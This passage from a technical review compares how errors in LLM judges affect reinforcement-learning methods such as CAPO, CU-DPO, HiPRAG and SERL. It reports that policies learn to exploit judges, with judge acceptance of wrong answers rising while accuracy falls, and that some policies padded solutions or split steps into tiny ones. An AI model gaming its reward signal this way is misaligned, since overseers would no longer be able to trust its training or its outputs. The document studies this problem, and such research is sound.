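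These shares may overstate the damage. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judge is still 16 times as likely to mark the wrong step as any particular correct step. If the false alarms fall at random, they spread over many kinds of correct step and act as a weak general penalty, while the penalties on a recurring mistake accumulate. Subtracting a group mean, as CAPO does, cancels much of this general penalty. But if the judge always objects to the same thing, such as a valid but unusual method, those penalties also accumulate, and the policy learns to stop using the method.

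### Voting and shared mistakes

At the 5% false-alarm rate, CAPO's intersection voting over four independent critiques would mark a given correct step as wrong about six times in a million ($0.05^4$). It would also cut recall from 80% to 41% ($0.8^4$), so it would miss most errors.

Mistakes that the judge repeats across critiques can cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose the judge misreads 3% of correct steps every time, perhaps because it doesn't know a theorem, and random errors bring its false-alarm rate to 5%. The vote removes the random errors and leaves $9\times0.03=0.27$ false marks per solution, against 0.41 deserved ones. The share of penalties on correct steps is then 40%, slightly higher than with a single critique, because the vote discards about half of the deserved marks but only two fifths of the false ones.

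### The cost of random errors

*CU-DPO*, the method in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, comes with an estimate of how much extra data random errors require. A judge scores whole solutions from 0 to 1, and the scores determine the preference pairs. The analysis assumes that each score lies within $\delta$ of the true value and that the errors are independent. With $N$ problems and $K$ solutions to each, the number of samples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best expected score then grows in proportion to

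$$NK\log K+\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{N\delta^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ measures how complex the reward function may be. The last term is the cost of the judge's noise. It depends on the square of $\delta$, so a judge that is twice as noisy adds four times as much.

To measure the noise, the researchers had their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, score 200 solutions five times each. Repeated scores of the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.087, from which they set $\delta=0.17$. With 450 problems, eight solutions each and $\epsilon=0.05$, the noise term is about 5,200 and the first term is 10,800, so noise adds about 48% to the first term. This is only a rough guide, because the formula omits constant factors. The proof multiplies the noise term by 8, and including that factor would make it nearly four times the first term.

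A more serious limitation is that scoring a solution repeatedly measures only how much the judge's scores vary. If a judge always overrated confident writing, its scores would not vary, so its estimated noise would be zero. More data would then teach the policy to write confidently. The researchers also tried four other judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose rankings agreed well with Qwen's (an average rank correlation of 0.80). This makes a bias specific to Qwen less likely, but all five models could share one. Qwen's scores did correlate strongly with correct answers and expert ratings, at 0.85, so they were still useful despite any bias.

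### Which mistakes do more harm

The harm from a mistake depends on how the method uses the label. If CAPO's judge misses an error in a failed solution, the wrong step still gets a penalty, though a smaller one than under GRPO. If the judge marks a correct step as wrong, that step gets the heaviest penalty available. In Mask-DPO, missing a falsehood in the chosen response does more damage than missing an error in CAPO's failed solutions, because training makes the falsehood more likely.

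*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy with three judges of different accuracy. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers questions by reasoning in steps and searching Wikipedia. The judge looks for two faults, over-search and under-search. Over-search means looking up something the policy could have answered from memory. To detect it, the researchers have the policy answer the search query without searching, and the judge checks whether that answer matches what the search produced. Under-search means relying on memory and getting something wrong, so the judge checks the step for factual and logical errors.

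A correct answer in the required format earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.4 times the share of steps with neither fault. An incorrect answer earns no bonus. The bonus applies to the whole run, so HiPRAG uses step labels without giving each step separate credit. The table compares the judges, with each judge's accuracy measured against human labels on 200 runs. The last two columns describe the trained policy.

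| Judge | Accuracy on over-search | Accuracy on under-search | Policy's correct answers | Policy's under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no bonus) | – | – | 59.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 95.6% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.5% | 94.5% | 64.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 92.5% | 63.4% | 42.4% |

Training with the weakest judge gained 4.1 points, compared with 4.8 with the strongest. The over-search rate stayed between 4.8% and 4.9% with all three judges, while the under-search rate rose as the judge got weaker. Wu and colleagues conclude that a judge does the most harm when it misses an under-search, because the agent learns to stop searching too soon and gives a wrong answer. Mistakes about over-search rarely change the answer, since the agent has the same information either way.

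Another experiment in the paper supports this. The policy answered 63.3% of questions correctly when the bonus covered only under-search, and 58.8% when it covered only over-search, which was slightly worse than with no bonus. Nearly all the benefit came from the under-search labels, so errors in those labels would probably reduce accuracy more than errors in the over-search labels.

This comparison covers two particular kinds of fault, though, not missed errors and false alarms in general. The accuracy figures combine misses with false alarms, and no experiment varied them separately. To limit false alarms, Wu and colleagues designed the judge to pass steps that are correct but incomplete, because penalising them would push the agent to search unnecessarily. All three judges were over 92% accurate, so the small loss with the weakest one is little guide to the effect of a judge that misplaces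 a third of the errors.

### Judges that give everything the same score

A judge can also fail by giving nearly every response the same score. Suppose response $i$ has outcome reward $o_i$ and judge's score $s_i=c+e_i$, where $c$ is a constant and no $e_i$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in size. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which gives

$$A_i=(o_i-\bar o)+(e_i-\bar e),$$

where the bars denote group means. The constant has disappeared. The scores of two responses differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the judge can't change their order if their outcome rewards differ by more than that. If the scores are exactly equal, the judge contributes nothing to the ranking. The same holds within a response. A judge that marks every step, or none, leaves CAPO with uniform credit, and one that gives all tokens the same weight turns the weighted loss back into ordinary DPO with a different $\beta$.

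Dividing by the standard deviation, which VPPO avoids, can make a nearly constant judge harmful. Suppose eight responses have the same outcome, and the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and the other 0.9. Their advantages are then $+0.38$ and $-2.65$, and would be the same if the lower score were 0.99.

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan computer programs. This model writes the reasoning, and a second model with fixed parameters turns it into code. Half the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. The other half is the judge's score for the reasoning multiplied by the reasoning's uplift, which is how much it raises the second model's success rate compared with no reasoning. When they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be the judge, it gave 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning the top score of 1. For those 573, the reward depends only on the tests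 and the uplift.

| Reward | Programs that passed (average of four benchmarks) |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests, and uplift × prompted judge | 51.5% |
| Tests, and uplift × trained reward model | 54.9% |

Training with the prompted judge worked no better than training without a judge. The resulting model scored 0.7 points lower, a difference of about 9 problems out of 1,228, which could be chance. The model trained with the trained reward model solved about 41 more problems than the one trained with the prompted judge. Han and colleagues had trained that reward model on groups of reasoning for the same problem, where each group had a sound version and several copies with a deliberately added error. On held-out mathematics problems, it ranked the sound version above a faulty one 99% of the time. Those errors came from the same process as the training data, so it may do less well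 on mistakes a policy makes naturally. Still, the judge's training seems to have mattered here, since both judges used the same rubric.

### Judge hacking as the policy learns

Reinforcement learning can train a policy to make more of the mistakes that its judge fails to detect. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied whether the speed and extent of this depend on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the judge's ability alone. To separate the two, Wang paired two policies with several judges, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges.

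The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After a round of supervised training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the study covered 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four training runs each. Each judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. It had to say immediately whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". Training used GRPO without a penalty for drift.

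The table shows some of the pairings and two control runs that used correct labels instead of a judge. The judge's ability is the chance that, before training, it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A judge that guessed would get 0.5.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's ability | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
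| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Correct labels | – | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Correct labels | – | – | 61% → 65% |

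Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but no pairing's average accuracy ever rose by as much as 4 points. The wrong answers that were accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. One was for a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

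In the control runs, correct labels raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger test of 500 problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. That policy could therefore have improved, but the judges' rewards didn't improve it. For the 0.5B policy, the gain from correct labels was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the judges may not be the reason it didn't improve. But correct labels didn't harm it either, which suggests that the judges did cause the collapses to 9% and 2%.

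For each pairing, Wang measured the depth of hacking as the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers late in training, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (accepting all of them). Depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ability (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap, where the interval included zero. Within each model family, hacking was less deep with the larger judge. Across families, judges of similar size differed widely, with depths of 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

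The results on speed also suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap between judge and policy, at least for depth. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a larger gap than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, yet it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison of two pairings, also chosen in advance, gave a result in the same direction. Wang cautions that 12 pairings can't formally separate the judge's ability from the gap, which partly depends on it. The study also has no judge much weaker than its policy. The smallest judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the 1.5B policy it judged.

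These findings all come from judging whole answers and apply only partly to step labels. In CAPO, a program checks the final answer, so a convincing wrong step can escape a penalty but can't earn the reward for a correct solution. CAPO's judge also writes a critique before deciding and has a reference solution, which would expose a sum like the one above. Step-DPO and Mask-DPO use fixed labels, so the policy can still learn the judge's consistent mistakes but can't find new ones during training. Judging steps also allows the policy to exploit the judge in ways that judging whole answers doesn't, such as the padding and tiny steps that CAPO's and VPPO's policies produced. Wang's results apply most directly where a judge scores new text throughout training and nothing else checks the outcome, as in training on general instructions.

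### Better credit or the judge's knowledge

Researchers disagree about why a stronger judge helps. It may help because training penalises the right words, or because the policy picks up the judge's knowledge. If the second explanation is right, training on the judge's own answers would be simpler and cheaper.

The evidence that the judge's knowledge matters is strongest when the judge writes text. RLMEC gained far more from imitating corrected solutions than from token-level supervision, and InT's retries mostly failed without a step informed by the reference solution. SWIFT takes only token weights from its teacher, but it can still serve as distillation.

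A label can convey very little of the judge's knowledge. The first wrong step of a ten-step solution is one of eleven possible answers, counting "none", so labelling it conveys at most 3.5 bits of information, whereas a rewrite may contain hundreds of words. The controls in CAPO (one verdict per solution) and RELC (rewards on random tokens) brought little or no benefit, which is hard to explain if the judge's knowledge matters and the location of its marks doesn't. A model trained on thousands of labels can still learn the judge's consistent preferences, including mistaken ones.

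Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, tried to keep the two apart by design. In their method, SERL, the outcome reward decides whether training raises or lowers the probability of an action, and a teacher changes only how much. The teacher is a copy of the policy that also sees what happened after the action. If $\Delta$ is the teacher's log-probability for a token minus the policy's, and $A$ is the GRPO advantage, the token's weight is

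$$w=\operatorname{clip}\big(e^{\operatorname{sgn}(A)\,\Delta},\,w_{\min},\,w_{\max}\big).$$

Suppose an agent clicks on the wrong product and the run fails. Given the result, the teacher rates the click as less plausible, so $\Delta$ is negative, the weight exceeds 1, and the click gets a larger penalty. A sensible search earlier in the same run gets a smaller penalty. The weight is never negative, so the teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward.

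The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Li and colleagues gave the teacher either the environment's response to the action or a judge's written assessment of the run, with these success rates:

| Information given to the teacher | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Environment's immediate response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| The same, and a successful run | 90.4% | 81.3% |
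| Assessment by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Assessment by Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Assessment by Kimi-K2.6, which also saw a successful run | 89.4% | 81.8% |

Replacing Qwen's assessments with those of Kimi-K2.6, a much stronger model, added about 10 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop. The policy was never trained to write the assessments, so it can't have gained by copying their text. This supports the view that a stronger judge helps by improving credit assignment.

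But the separation isn't complete, because SERL's loss also has a small term that pulls the policy's actions directly towards the teacher's, and this term can transfer knowledge. The published settings appear to let the weights change a token's update by at most about 10%, and only in the first 50 training steps. That seems too little to explain a 15-point gain, so the extra term may have produced part of it. Even where credit assignment explains the whole gain, the judge needs knowledge to find the error. It is still disputed whether the policy learns facts or methods it could not have found by itself.

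### Replacing a stronger judge

The developers of the most capable model have no stronger model to judge it. One proposal is to use the policy itself, or a model of similar ability, as the judge, on the grounds that checking is easier than solving. SRPO's self-location and CU-DPO's results give this some support. CU-DPO used a 7B judge, slightly smaller than most of its policies, and raised the accuracy of an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on 150 difficult mathematics problems from 64.2% to 69.8%, or by about eight problems. HiPRAG's over-search test suggests another option, which is to give the judge an easier task. In that test the judge only has to decide whether two answers match, and the 4B judge did this almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini.

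Wang's results are the main evidence against using a judge that is only as capable as the policy. The Qwen2.5-1.5B judge solved 60.5% of the held-out problems, about the same as the 1.5B policy. During training with that judge, the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 43% while the judge's acceptance rate rose to 99%. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the weaker judge was the policy's own starting model. Its assessments added only about one point on ALFWorld, but five on WebShop, where long page histories may have exceeded what the judge could read at once. A judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the policy will tend to accept the policy's mistakes, and sampling more judgments from it won't help.

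The alternative is to give the judge information that the policy lacked when it wrote the response. In SERL, the environment's immediate response worked about as well as Kimi-K2.6's assessments and required no outside model. But success on ALFWorld dropped to 76.1% when the teacher saw the immediate response, the rest of the run and a successful run together. Li and colleagues suggest that later events are hard to attribute to any one action. PROVER also uses information that no model had beforehand, because it retries from a suspected error and assigns credit based on the outcomes of the new attempts.

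These substitutes need an environment that responds to mistakes or a program that can check outcomes. A shopping site shows an error page after a bad click, but a false sentence in a biography or a gap in a long proof triggers no such response. Known facts can be checked against a reference text, as in Mask-DPO. For new proofs, a formal proof checker can confirm each step if the policy writes in a language the checker accepts. For ordinary prose on questions not covered by any reference text, human experts are the main remaining source of labels.
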